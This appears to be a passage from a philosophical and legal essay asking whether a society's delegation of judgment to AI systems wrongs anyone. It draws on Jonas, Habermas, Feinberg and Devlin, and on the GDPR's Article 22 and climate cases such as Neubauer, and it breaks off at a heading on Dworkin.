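The simplest argument for this view uses Hohfeld's point that every claim matches somebody else's duty. A falling branch has no duty to miss anyone, because only a being that can respond to reasons can have duties. If no such being were left, nobody would have a duty to anyone, and so nobody would have a claim. The will theory of rights gives a similar result, but this argument does not depend on it. Even if babies have rights, as the interest theory allows, they have them because someone else can owe them care, so babies in a world without anyone else would need care but have no claim to it.

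This explains how claims could end, but it does not show that anyone must prevent that, since nobody in the world of babies is breaking a duty. Two German philosophers, Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas, tried to explain why people who still have duties should care whether anyone has them later.

### Jonas and the duty to keep duties possible

Some of the main ideas in Jonas's best-known book, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), go back to a lecture, *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas 1972). In it he argued that earlier ethics concerned people living at the same time. "Love thy neighbour", for example, is about someone close enough to help or hurt. People could assume that nature would survive whatever they did to it and that there would be human beings in the future. Modern technology, he argued, has made both depend on what people decide.

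Kant's test for right action is whether someone could, without contradiction, will that everybody act on the same principle. That test doesn't help here, because there is no contradiction in the thought that humanity will end one day, or that people now will gain their happiness by making later generations miserable. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, meant more for public policy than for private conduct. Under it, we must act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". In another wording, we must include "the future wholeness of Man" in what we will. The words "genuine" and "wholeness" imply that humanity's survival in some reduced form might not be enough.

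In the book, Jonas denies that this duty rests on anyone's rights. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021), a reconstruction of his argument, explains that people who do not exist cannot claim anything and can never do anything for us in return. Jonas holds that responsibility arises when something vulnerable is in somebody's power, and his model is a newborn. It has made no agreement with anyone and has nothing to offer, but he thinks its breathing is enough to oblige the people around it to look after it.

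Future people do not exist yet, so Jonas needs a further step. Human beings are the only beings we know of that can take responsibility, and if they disappeared, responsibility would disappear with them. He argues that anyone who has responsibility must therefore also make sure that others will exist to bear it later. Strictly speaking, we owe this to "the Idea of Man" and not to any future individual.

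This avoids the non-identity problem. Ruth, who was born because the invented country voted yes, cannot say that the vote made her worse off, but Jonas's argument does not require her to. The voters had to make sure that whoever was alive in the two-hundredth year, whether Ruth or Hugo, could take responsibility. But they owed this duty to an idea, which cannot resent anything or accept an apology, so if they broke it, they acted wrongly without wronging anybody.

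Ruth's contentment would not help the voters' case either. Jonas thinks the notion of happiness is too uncertain to establish what a truly human life requires, so he puts future people's capacity for duty before their happiness. He applies the same thought to politics. According to Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, Jonas holds that a statesman must do nothing that would prevent others like him from appearing later. The parliament of the tenth year used its decision-making power in a way that eventually left nobody fit to sit in parliament.

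### What is left without the metaphysics

Having a duty does not imply that one must keep duties in existence. A debtor has to repay what he owes, but he need not make sure that there will always be debtors. Jonas saw that he needed a further premise, that it is better for there to be something than nothing, and he looked for it in metaphysics.

Jonas argues that only what exists can have value, and that the capacity to have value is itself valuable, "the value of all values", so existence is better than nothing. To support this, he argues that every organism works to stay alive, which shows that nature contains purposes, and he thinks it certain that having purposes is better than having none.

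This is easy to resist. If only existing things can be good, then only existing things can be bad, and a pessimist could count the absence of suffering in favour of nothingness. Theis points out that Jonas admits in a footnote to exploiting a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views, and concludes that Jonas postulates the link between being and value without proving it. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that our only reason to accept Jonas's picture of the world is that it fits certain intuitions, such as the one about the newborn, and that some people may not share them. The main objection is sound, because someone can feel the full force of a baby's need and still deny that existence as such is good. The point that some people may not share the intuitions is weak, since one callous person does not refute a duty any more than a colour-blind person refutes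 the difference between red and green.

Theis also asks who is entitled to say what a "true" human being is, and suspects that Jonas was relying on the biblical idea that God made people in his image. *Responsibility* (Chernilo, 2017) quotes a passage that makes this less worrying, in which Jonas says the most important thing is to "keep open the horizon of possibilities", not to preserve one particular image of man. On this reading, the voters of the tenth year were free to choose an unusual way of life, but it was a mistake to choose one that left their descendants unable to choose another.

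A more modest argument still holds without any metaphysics. As long as there are babies, sick people and animals, somebody must be able to look after them. Anyone who accepts duties towards the people of the two-hundredth year therefore has a reason to want someone around who can carry those duties out. This gives no reason to keep responsibility for its own sake, and whether humanity has final value, as Frick holds, is a separate question. The argument is also weaker if something other than people can carry out the duties. In the invented country, the systems look after the sick better than people did, but they may not be able to do things that count only if a person does them himself, such as apologising to his brother.

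### Habermas's designed child

Habermas (2003) reaches a similar conclusion without saying anything about the value of being. In *The Future of Human Nature*, he considers parents who have an embryo's genes altered to give their child a talent they want it to have, such as a talent for mathematics. He accepts in principle that doctors might correct a gene that causes terrible suffering, because we can assume that the child would later agree, but we can't assume this about a talent for mathematics.

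Habermas does not think these parents violate their child's moral rights. The embryo does not yet have the full rights of a person. The woman it becomes has the same legal freedoms as everyone else, and her parents have not taken any basic goods from her or forced her to do anything. He sees the danger in "the uncertain status of a person as a bearer of potential rights".

He thinks people must belong to a community of free and equal persons before they can hold and use particular rights within it. A member of a tennis club, for example, can complain if the treasurer refuses to let her vote. Someone who never joined because she grew up believing she was not the sort of person who joins clubs can't make that complaint, because she has no vote.

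Belonging to the moral community depends partly on people seeing themselves as authors of their own lives and as nobody's product. If a girl of sixteen learns that her parents designed her to have a talent, she may feel that they are co-authors of her life. She cannot make the relationship equal, because she can never design them. Habermas fears that she would find it harder to take sole responsibility for her life and to deal with others as their equal.

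He then asks why anyone should want to belong to such a community. Moral reasons cannot settle this, since they count only for people who already take part in morality. He also asks why complex societies shouldn't drop their norms altogether and let "systemic" mechanisms steer them. He wrote this in 2002, but it comes close to describing the invented country.

For Habermas, whether to go on being moral at all is an ethical question for the whole species. He uses "moral" for questions about how people can live together justly, and "ethical" for questions about who we are and want to be. A woman asks an ethical question when she wonders whether to become a nun, and a nation does so when it decides how to remember its crimes. He thinks we should stay moral because life without guilt, forgiveness or solidarity would not be worth living. He admits that this is not a moral argument and does not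 have the force of one. He worries more that people will slowly get used to practices that undermine morality than that they will argue themselves out of it.

This gives the voters of the tenth year a reason to hesitate even if no one has a complaint. But the reason is weaker than Habermas suggests. Life in the invented country does seem worth living. People there love their children, thank their friends and say sorry, even if they do these things on advice. We might think such a life hollow and prefer our own, but that is far from finding it unbearable.

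### Nagel, McCarthy, Birnbacher and Harris

Habermas's critics doubt that designed children would suffer in the way he describes. In a postscript, Habermas reports that the American philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy did not see why it should matter where someone's genes came from. We all owe ours to our parents' choice of partner and to chance. A girl with a gift for mathematics can neglect it and become a musician, whether or not anyone planned the gift.

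Habermas replies that once parents can choose, someone is answerable for the result. The girl can demand to know why they picked mathematics when music would have been more useful to her, and he doubts that anyone can take responsibility for handing out another person's talents. That may be a good reason for parents not to choose, but it does not show that the girl's own standing has suffered. When she calls her parents to account, she seems to be acting as a full member of the moral community.

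The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher pointed to test-tube babies, who grew up without anyone doubting that they were equals. Habermas replied that he was worried about how designed people would see themselves, not how others would treat them. Birnbacher also doubted that anyone would object to having been given more of a trait that is useful in almost any life, such as a good memory. Habermas answered that people who cannot forget may suffer for it, and that a very intelligent child may attract envy. Parents cannot know in advance how a trait will turn out, but the same is true of the school they choose.

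John Harris, a British philosopher who criticises Habermas in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), takes this comparison further. Parents constantly make decisions, some of them irreversible, for children who are too young to consent. Parents who could improve a child's genes but leave them alone are also making a decision without the child's consent.

The critics seem to be right about genes. The claim that designed people would feel like products is a guess about their psychology, and Habermas himself wonders at one point why they shouldn't just shrug and say "so what?" But the critics' case relies on the ability to judge for oneself, which the invented country has taken away. Because the designed girl can still make up her own mind, the critics are not worried about her. She can ignore her talent, blame her parents for it, or decide that they did well. Felix, who was three weeks old at the referendum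 and never learned to judge, can do none of this for himself.

### On which side a childhood without judging falls

Habermas sharply distinguishes upbringing from genetic design. Parents who push their son towards the law have reasons, even if he is too young to follow them. At twenty-five he can ask what the reasons were, reject them and become a baker. Even a neurosis may ease once the person understands how it arose. A genetic programme does not work through reasons, so he could not contest it in this way.

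By Habermas's own standard, Felix is worse placed than the girl with the gift for mathematics, even though nobody altered his genes and his childhood therefore seems to belong on the harmless side of the line. Contesting an upbringing takes judgment, because people have to look back at what the adults did, weigh whether it was right and take a stand on it. The girl can do this about her genes, but Felix cannot do it about his childhood.

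Habermas comes close to saying so himself. He considers a child whose parents drill her in tennis or the violin before she is old enough to refuse. He says that if this training permanently sets the course of her life, it is open to the same objection as genetic design. He also mentions the opposite case, a young man who reproaches his parents for not developing his talents. So the objection depends on whether the person can later undo or answer what others did to them, not on biology.

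Perhaps Felix can, if he learns to judge as an adult. Ruth has nobody to teach her, so the argument is much stronger in her case.

Nobody designed either of them, which may seem to matter. Felix's parents stopped teaching, but they did not order a son who couldn't judge, as other parents might order a mathematician. Felix still has a co-author, because he has relied on his phone to settle every hard question of his life, whereas a genetic designer intervenes only once, before birth.

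Felix also differs from the embryo in a way that counts against Habermas's claim that no right is at stake. That claim depends partly on the embryo not yet being a person. But on Habermas's account, other people treat a child as "one of us" from birth, and the child gradually learns to see itself that way. Felix was therefore already a member when his country stopped preparing children for membership. He can say that his country failed him, and this looks like an ordinary claim of the same kind as his sister's.

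The third answer is needed mainly for people like Ruth, because nobody could have failed her before she was conceived. Habermas discusses a similar difficulty. He thinks some genetic choices, such as choosing a child's sex, are so fundamental that the child would otherwise have been somebody else. She cannot object that her parents should have left her as she was, but he insists that other people can still criticise the choice. Similarly, someone who voted no in the tenth year could object to the sort of life her neighbours were arranging for whoever came next, even if Ruth could not.

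### If only part of judgment goes

Jonas and Habermas both write about conditions without which there would be no morality, but most real losses would be far less complete. Even in the invented country, a man of the sixtieth year who has borrowed a ladder knows that he must give it back. He can do so without weighing anything, so he has a duty and the ladder's owner has a claim. He is lost, and asks his phone, only when the case is harder, for example if the owner turns up drunk and wants the ladder to climb on the roof. People in this country no longer judge hard cases themselves, but they still have claims on one another. The man with the felled apple tree lives in a much worse place than this.

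Jonas also addresses smaller losses in the lecture, where he discusses giving schoolchildren drugs to make them learn and using electrodes to calm aggressive people. He says that whenever an impersonal mechanism replaces the human way of dealing with a human problem, people lose some of their dignity and move a step "from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems".

This is hard to believe of a machine that decides parking appeals. Habermas reports an objection from the philosopher Ludwig Siep that a step towards a disaster is not the same as the disaster itself. The strength of an argument about where a practice may lead depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely the practice is to lead there. Jonas's rule for such uncertainty was to give prophecies of doom more weight than prophecies of bliss, which is sensible when a loss cannot be reversed. But a country that refuses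 to delegate anything also takes risks, and if the systems would save 2,000 patients a year, the prediction that refusing them would do serious harm is fairly reliable.

Jonas's and Habermas's views also differ when the loss is partial. Taken literally, Jonas's demand that responsibility should not disappear from the world would be met if a few hundred people in a mountain valley went on judging while everyone else stopped. Habermas could not accept this, because everyone else would depend on the people in the valley and could never change places with them, which is the kind of dependence he objects to between the designer and the designed. His version of the view concerns each person rather than the world as a whole, so it applies well before everyone has stopped judging.

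### If machines can bear responsibility

Jonas's demand might also be met without human judges. Suppose the systems of the invented country are moved by a baby's need, regret their mistakes and deserve blame when they are careless. Responsibility would then continue even if every human being gave it up. Jonas assumed that only human beings can bear responsibility, and *Responsibility to Others in the Future* criticizes him for never explaining why other beings lack the freedom responsibility requires.

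He could answer that his imperative refers to genuine *human* life. But he gave human beings priority because they alone can be responsible, and if that is false, he needs another reason. His philosophy of biology suggests one. As Chernilo explains, Jonas thought that an organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or die, and that its own existence therefore matters to it. Perhaps only something that can die understands what a vulnerable creature needs. But this would need an argument, and a machine might have something to lose even if it did not eat or breathe.

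A better reply comes from Jonas's own model of responsibility, parents' care for their children. According to Theis, Jonas thought this care includes raising children to take responsibility themselves. Parents who fed and protected their son perfectly until he was forty, but never let him decide anything, would have failed at it. If the systems were responsible for people in this sense, they would teach Felix to judge and then leave some decisions to him. The systems guide people from childhood and settle nearly everything for them, so they are more like parents than like a doctor, who is responsible for her patients without having to teach them medicine. Systems that were responsible in Jonas's sense could not permanently do the job that the invented country gave them.

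Whether the loss would end all claims also depends on whether the machines can have duties. If they cannot, and people lose that capacity too, then nobody owes anybody anything. If they can, people would still have claims, as babies have claims on adults. Felix could be owed medicine, a fair hearing and perhaps an education. But if people lost the capacity for duties altogether, nobody could have a claim on them, and they would no longer be the equals of those who looked after them.

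## Remedies that need a right-holder

As long as people can still have duties to one another, Felix may be right that his country owed him an education in judging, but to win in court he would need more than a good moral argument. *Oposa vs. Factoran* (Davide, 1993), a Philippine Supreme Court judgment, lists what a claimant must show: a legal right of her own, a matching duty on the defendant, and an act or omission by the defendant that violates that right. Winning will also do her little good unless the remedy repairs something for her.

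The courts could easily identify the first group, the adults of the tenth year, but would find it harder to identify a breach. Most of those adults voted for the change, and the rest were lawfully outvoted. A court can set aside an act of parliament only if a higher law, such as a constitution, binds parliament, and such a law rarely gives a magistrate a right to keep her power to pass sentence. A shoplifter sentenced by a machine might do better by relying on the right to a fair trial. In the eleventh year the remedy would be simple, because a human judge could hear the case again.

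Felix and his sister could rely on the right to education, which many constitutions and treaties guarantee and which binds the state. They would have to persuade the court that this right includes learning to weigh reasons. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child would help them, since it says education should prepare children for "responsible life in a free society". If they won while they were still in school, the court could order their schools to bring the lessons back.

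Ruth was conceived long after the vote, and the voters are dead, but she could sue the state that held the referendum, which still exists. To show a breach, she would have to establish that she had a right to be raised as someone who can judge, which is disputed. Even if she won, nobody could carry out an order to teach her. Somebody would also have to notice her grievance, decide that it was worth pursuing, and rule on it, but Ruth would ask her phone whether to sue, and one of the systems would decide the case.

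### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known legal right against machine decisions is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing someone a loan can count, but recommending a film does not. A machine may still decide alone if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

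AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice read it the same way in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, and held that the ban applies even if nobody invokes it. The court also held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the final choice.

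In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the article in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would have let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise among the member states' governments appears to have dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position was heading into talks with the other EU institutions. The 2016 wording stays in force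 until those talks produce a law.

Article 22 would have changed little in the invented country. Parliament passed a law making the systems' decisions final, and the article's second exception allows such a law if it contains suitable safeguards. The automatic review of every appeal might count as a suitable safeguard, although a strict court could insist on a human reviewer. The article would not have covered the advice people got from their phones about their own lives.

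### A right that people stop using

Suppose parliament had been more generous and let everyone with a grave case choose a human judge. There are 200,000 such cases a year, and a judge needs to hear about 400 a year to stay in practice. If one person in ten chose a human, the resulting 20,000 cases would keep fifty judges in practice. If one in a hundred did, there would be enough cases for five judges. If one in a thousand did, there would be 200 cases, too few for even one judge.

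The state has granted every request for human judgment and violated nobody's right. But each person who chose the machine, as she was entitled to do, made the human alternative slightly worse for everyone else. The right protects each person's choice, but the practice of human judgment only as long as enough people happen to use it.

Parliament could keep judges in practice by making the right to a human judge impossible to waive. But a defendant who preferred the machine because it makes fewer mistakes would then have to accept a greater risk of wrongful conviction to maintain the judges' skills, and it is hard to see how the right would still be his.

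American scholars have had a similar argument about privacy law. Waldman (2022), in *Privacy's Rights Trap*, criticises laws built on individual rights, including the right to have a human involved in automated decisions. In Waldman's view, such rights leave regulation to individuals who mostly cannot do it, and let technology companies decide what the rights mean in practice. Waldman also argues that they teach people to see privacy as their own responsibility and crowd out reforms that would address the social harm directly. Solove, in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, adds that people lack the time and expertise to exercise their rights against every organisation that holds their data, and that rights can be at most a "supporting actor". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* finds the same reliance on individual rights in recent bills before the US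 Congress.

The point about burdens applies especially to judgment. To use a right to a human decision well, a person has to judge whether a human decision is worth waiting for in her case. As people get worse at judging, they get worse at using the right meant to protect judgment. The claim about crowding out is harder to assess, because a parliament that has granted an opt-out may feel it has done enough, but might otherwise have done nothing.

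Kaminski (2022), in *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')*, agrees that individual rights are not enough but argues that privacy law needs them, because they express the dignity and autonomy it exists to protect and because they help with problems that central regulation predictably runs into. For example, a regulator may never hear of a bad system unless someone it has treated badly can complain. Rights also give people something to organise around, and one person's victory can become a rule for everyone. The SCHUFA case began with one woman who was refused a loan, and the ruling affects everyone in the EU whom a credit agency scores.

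### Children, older women and people not yet born

Much of the law on victims who are hard to identify comes from environmental cases. In 1990 a group of Filipino children, acting through their parents, sued the environment secretary to have all the country's timber licences cancelled. They said that the Philippines had about 16 million hectares of rainforest twenty-five years earlier, that only 850,000 hectares of old-growth forest remained, and that the government had licensed companies to log 3.89 million hectares. They said they were suing for their own generation and for "generations yet unborn".

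The trial judge dismissed the case because he could find no specific legal right in it, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. Davide relied on the constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" and held that the children could sue for later generations as well as themselves. He reasoned that in asserting their own right, they were also fulfilling a duty to protect it for those generations.

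The decision is narrower than it sounds. The children had a right of their own, so the court did not have to decide whether unborn people could be the only claimants. It let the case go ahead and allowed the children to add the companies as defendants, but it did not cancel any licences. Justice Feliciano agreed with the result but complained that almost anything could fall under a right to a healthy ecology. He wanted the claimants to name a "specific, operable legal right", partly so that the defendants would know what they had to answer. A right to "human judgment" would invite the same complaint, so Felix and his sister would do better to name the lessons they wanted back.

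In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide who counts as a victim of climate change. Four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The court held that an individual is a victim only if climate change affects her especially severely and she has a pressing need for individual protection. None of the four met this test. The association could still bring the case because it existed to defend people against climate change and represented those at risk. It won, mainly under the right to respect for private and family life.

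In climate cases, a group can succeed at the European Court of Human Rights even if the court does not recognise any of its members as a victim. That might encourage an association of people who want to go on judging, but the court based this rule on special features of climate change, and in 2025 it refused to extend it to associations complaining about toxic waste near Naples. The court also said that states owe their obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights to people now alive, although later generations will probably bear a heavier burden from climate change.

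Two other courts discussed future generations in advisory opinions in 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences states face when climate change harms present and future generations. The court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' duties, not as a separate right held by future people. It also held that states owe their main climate duties to the international community as a whole, so any state can object to a breach, even if the people who will suffer most are not yet born. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further, recognising a right to a healthy climate that, in its collective form, protects present and future generations as well as other species. Neither court ordered anyone to act, and someone now alive would still have to bring a case on behalf of the unborn.

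### Freedom used up in advance

In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), usually known as *Neubauer*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found a way to protect the future without giving rights to people who do not yet exist. The case concerned a climate law that limited emissions until 2030 but lacked sufficient provisions for the years after. The complainants included children and young adults. The court held that unborn people have no fundamental rights yet. The state has a duty to protect them, but nobody holds a corresponding right. The court also held that two environmental associations could not sue as "advocates of nature".

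The young complainants won by relying on their own future freedom. The court's reasoning went roughly as follows.

1. Carbon dioxide stays in the air, so any limit on warming leaves a fixed budget of emissions.
2. The constitution obliges the state to stop the warming. As the budget runs out, the state will have to restrict whatever causes emissions, which includes nearly everything people do.
3. The more the law allows before 2030, the harsher and more sudden those restrictions will be.
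4. So the law already affects the freedom that the complainants will have after 2030, and nobody can undo this later.

If the complainants in Germany had to wait until the restrictions arrived, it might be too late for a court to help. They could therefore sue at once, even though almost everyone in Germany was in the same position. Complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal could not make this argument because German restrictions would not apply to them.

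The court found that the lack of adequate rules for the years after 2030 violated the complainants' rights, and it gave parliament until the end of 2022 to supply them. It did not find that Germany had failed to protect anyone from climate change itself, a question on which it gives parliament a lot of room. Nobody received damages. Parliament changed the law within months and raised the target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 55% to 65%. But International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports that a later government reversed parts of the new law, and that claimants in a new lawsuit say German policy no longer complies with the ruling.

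*Neubauer* protects the rights that people alive today will have when they are older. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* describes the decision as inventing a duty to respect those future rights. The court has also limited this duty. It refused to hear eleven complaints, mostly from minors and young adults, about the climate laws of individual German states, as Clean Energy Wire reports in *Constitutional court declines to accept climate cases against state legislatures*. Individual states have no fixed emissions budgets, so the complainants could not show that state laws were using one up.

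### What a young claimant would have to prove

Felix's sister was eight in the tenth year, so she turns eighteen in the twentieth and can then sue in her own name. She would argue that what the country delegates now will take away freedom she will want at forty, which is a claim about her own rights rather than Ruth's.

First, she needs a freedom that the constitution protects and that depends on judgment. The right to vote is a promising candidate. In a 2011 ruling that *Neubauer* cites, the German court held that voters can complain if parliament gives away so much control over public money that later parliaments can no longer decide for themselves. It rejected the complaints before it, which concerned help for Greece and other euro countries. By the same reasoning, a vote has little effect if nobody in parliament can overrule the systems.

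She also has to identify something the state did. The law that made the systems' decisions final is an obvious choice, but the habit of asking a phone about everything is not an act of the state. She could argue only that the state should have protected her from that habit. The German court finds a breach of the duty to protect only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short.

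The hardest thing to prove is that the loss cannot be reversed. Scientists can estimate how much carbon dioxide is compatible with a given temperature, but no one has a comparable estimate for judgment. The closest substitute is the number of people who can still teach it. Suppose the youngest magistrate in the tenth year is thirty and retires at seventy, in the fiftieth year. If training a successor takes five years, it has to begin by the forty-fifth. But that assumes the magistrate can still sentence well after thirty-five years without practice. Nobody knows how quickly such a skill fades, and the colonoscopy studies disagree even about a much simpler skill over a much shorter time.

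The state could reply that the systems would make excellent teachers. If they could teach anyone to judge whenever the country wanted, the loss would be reversible and her case would probably fail. Uncertainty would also hurt her case more than it hurt the climate complainants'. The court reads the German constitution's environmental clause as requiring parliament to take reliable signs of irreversible damage seriously even before the science is settled. Few constitutions have a similar clause about judgment.

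The comparison with *Neubauer* works well in one respect. The restrictions in that case would come from the law as well as the weather, because the constitution would require them. The law could similarly come to require that machines make the decisions. A state has to protect patients and defendants from avoidable mistakes, and once human doctors and judges are badly out of practice, letting them decide may breach that duty. By delegating now, the country would be creating a legal obligation to keep delegating, which Felix's sister could not simply vote away.

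Finally, she has to show that the gains do not justify the loss. She should challenge the closure of the school lessons and sentencing seminars rather than the medical systems, which save 2,000 patients a year. Closing the lessons and seminars saved no lives, and keeping them would have cost little. She could also ask for a plan, as the German complainants got. Parliament would have to say how many people should remain able to judge, in which fields, and who would teach them.

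She is a better claimant than a retired magistrate who voted yes, because she agreed to nothing and has most of her life ahead of her. She is also better placed than Ruth, because some people could still teach her. If she won, the order would help whoever was born later, whether Ruth or Hugo, and neither would need a right to benefit from it.

### What money could replace

If she sues too late for lessons to help, the court may be able to award only money. Damages are meant to put a claimant in the position she would have been in without the wrong, and this can work even for a failure of education. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored an award to a woman whose dyslexia a local authority psychologist had missed when she was at school. Some of her losses could be measured in money, such as lower earnings and the cost of tuition.

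Felix's loss has no such price. At forty he earns as much as anyone else, because nobody in the country is paid to judge, so a court that measured his loss by his income would award him nothing. It could pick a figure anyway, as courts do for the loss of a leg, but a man who has lost a leg can buy an artificial one. Felix could buy lessons in judging if anybody still gave them, but in that case the court should order the lessons directly. American courts sometimes order "compensatory education" for disabled pupils whose schools have failed them, to make up for what they missed. Even with lessons, Felix would have few people to judge with, because his neighbours were not parties to the case and would get no lessons.

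Compensation could also make the loss easier to accept. Suppose a court awards 5,000 euros to each of a million children who missed the lessons, for a total of five billion euros, and keeping the lessons and the human courts would have cost one billion a year. Beyond five years, paying compensation is cheaper than keeping them. A finance minister could then settle every claim in full and leave the law faculties closed.

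## Protective duties that no one can claim as a right

The finance minister can settle claims with money because there are people to pay. If the loss of judgment is bad without wronging anyone, or if it takes away what makes claims possible, the duty to prevent it is owed to no one who could accept money instead. But such a duty is harder to justify. When the state stops one man from hitting another, it can point to the person it is protecting. A law that made people keep exercising judgment for its own sake would restrict them without protecting anyone in particular, and many liberals think no state may do that.

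### Feinberg on evils that wrong nobody

Joel Feinberg gave the fullest defence of this limit in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last of his four volumes on what the criminal law may forbid. His *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* (1987) had already distinguished evils that give somebody a grievance, such as theft and cheating, from "free-floating" evils, which wrong nobody in particular, so nobody can demand protection from them. His possible examples of free-floating evils include defaming people who died long ago and making money by pandering to other people's debased tastes. He did not insist that these are evils, but argued that the criminal law should leave them alone even if they are, because punishment brands someone as a wrongdoer, and the state should do that only to people who violate the rights of others.

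On the impersonal view, the loss of human judgment is what Feinberg calls a "free-floating evil", one that makes the world worse without wronging anyone. He would therefore not let parliament fine a man for asking an AI whether to forgive his brother.

In the book he conceded a little more. According to the course notes *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, he held that free-floating evils count, but not enough to outweigh the value of autonomy. One of the hardest cases he discussed came from the American writer Irving Kristol, who imagined well-paid volunteers fighting to the death in a stadium before adults who had bought tickets. Feinberg replied that people who enjoyed such shows might become dangerously indifferent to suffering, which would be an ordinary reason to ban the shows. But the case is awkward for a liberal, because most people would want the ban even if watching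 made the spectators no more indifferent to suffering.

Feinberg separately considered the wish to preserve a way of life, which H. L. A. Hart had called the "conservative thesis" in his debate with the English judge Patrick Devlin. The thesis, as quoted in The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*, treats a majority's moral environment as "a thing of value to be defended from change". Feinberg accepted that the passing of a way of life can be a real loss, and that those who love it can object if someone ends it by force or fraud. But if it passes because people have freely stopped living that way, the criminal law could preserve it only by making them live in a way they have rejected.

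That describes private life in the invented country, where no law stopped anyone from settling moral questions alone. It doesn't describe the courts, because Parliament ended human sentencing by statute and could restore it the same way without punishing any citizen.

### George's reply

Robert George, a legal philosopher who defends laws against immorality, reviewed Feinberg's book in the *Michigan Law Review*. As its title suggests, *Moralistic Liberalism and Legal Moralism* (George 1990) argues that Feinberg's liberalism is a moral doctrine too. It puts personal autonomy above other goods, which is a controversial view about how to live. In *Making Men Moral* (1993), George went further, arguing that a choice is not valuable merely because someone made it freely, so the law takes little from people when it removes a worthless option. He also argued that people form their characters in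 a shared "moral ecology", which private choices can damage much as factories damage a river. In *Legal Moralism and Liberalism*, Murphy admits that George's work made him seriously doubt his earlier belief that the liberals had won this argument.

The charge of moralism does little to weaken Feinberg's position, because he openly says that protecting people's rights is a moral aim. The point about worthless options applies more strongly to the gladiators than to the phones, because a daughter who takes good advice about her father's care has not chosen something worthless.

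The comparison with ecology fits judging better, because each person who stops arguing about hard cases leaves their neighbours with one fewer person to argue with. But a dirty river is bad for the people who drink from it. If the comparison holds, the loss of judging is also bad for particular people, such as the woman with the Thursday meetings, and George has found a shared interest rather than an impersonal good.

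### Protecting what law itself needs

Devlin's better-known argument, which Hart called the "disintegration thesis", was that a shared morality holds a society together, so a society may defend its morality as it defends itself against treason. A similar argument follows from the view that no one could have claims if human judgment were lost. On that view, the loss would end all rights, and a state that exists to protect rights seems entitled to prevent it.

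The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* draws on Bernard Williams to show what is wrong with Devlin's version. Stricter enforcement of its racial laws might have prolonged apartheid in South Africa, but apartheid had no right to survive. This objection is much weaker against a law that protects judgment. Devlin wanted to protect whatever most people firmly believed, whereas the ability to judge lets people discover that their society believes something vile.

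A different weakness of Devlin's argument does apply here. Murphy points out that Devlin had little more than hunches and anecdotes to show that private sexual acts undermined society. Anyone who says that automated parking appeals will end moral life is also guessing. The argument supports inexpensive precautions while the danger is uncertain, but a state would need much better evidence before forcing anyone to do anything on this ground.

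### Forbidding, taxing, paying and teaching

Joseph Raz thinks principled limits apply to the state's methods, not its goals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, a government may pursue any sound moral goal, but coercion invades people's autonomy and expresses disrespect for them. So it matters a great deal how the invented country's parliament tries to preserve judgment. It could ban phones from answering moral questions, tax the answers, pay for people to judge, or teach children how.

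A ban is the hardest measure to defend because it takes the choice away and treats those who still make it as offenders. A tax of one euro a question leaves the choice open and condemns nobody. But the difference is not always so great. The encyclopedia gives the example of a state that replaces heavy tobacco taxes with small fines for possession, so that even persistent smokers pay less than before. And a tax of 500 euros a question would amount to a ban for everyone but the rich.

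Subsidies restrict nobody's choice of how to live, although compulsory taxes fund them. Even Feinberg supported them. In *Problems at the Root of Law*, a review of Feinberg's last book, Shafer-Landau reports that Feinberg thought some art worth valuing for what it is, apart from any benefit, and took this as a reason to require people to support it. Feinberg would tax everyone to maintain an impersonal good, even though he would not imprison anyone to prevent an impersonal bad.

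The Other Journal's *Art in Public* (2009) describes an "indignant taxpayer" who thinks justice requires people to pay for a facility only in proportion to how much they benefit from it. Feinberg tried to convince him that some things have value apart from their benefits, but the critic Richard Manning noticed that the man could agree and still refuse to pay. Manning would instead tell him that his principle is false. That seems the better answer, since hardly anyone thinks childless people should stop paying for schools.

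Teaching is the easiest to justify. Children have to go to school anyway, and lessons in judgment leave them free to ask their phones about everything as adults. If Felix was entitled to such lessons, teaching him also gives him something he was owed, and the state can defend it without appealing to an impersonal value.

### Dworkin on the structure of a culture

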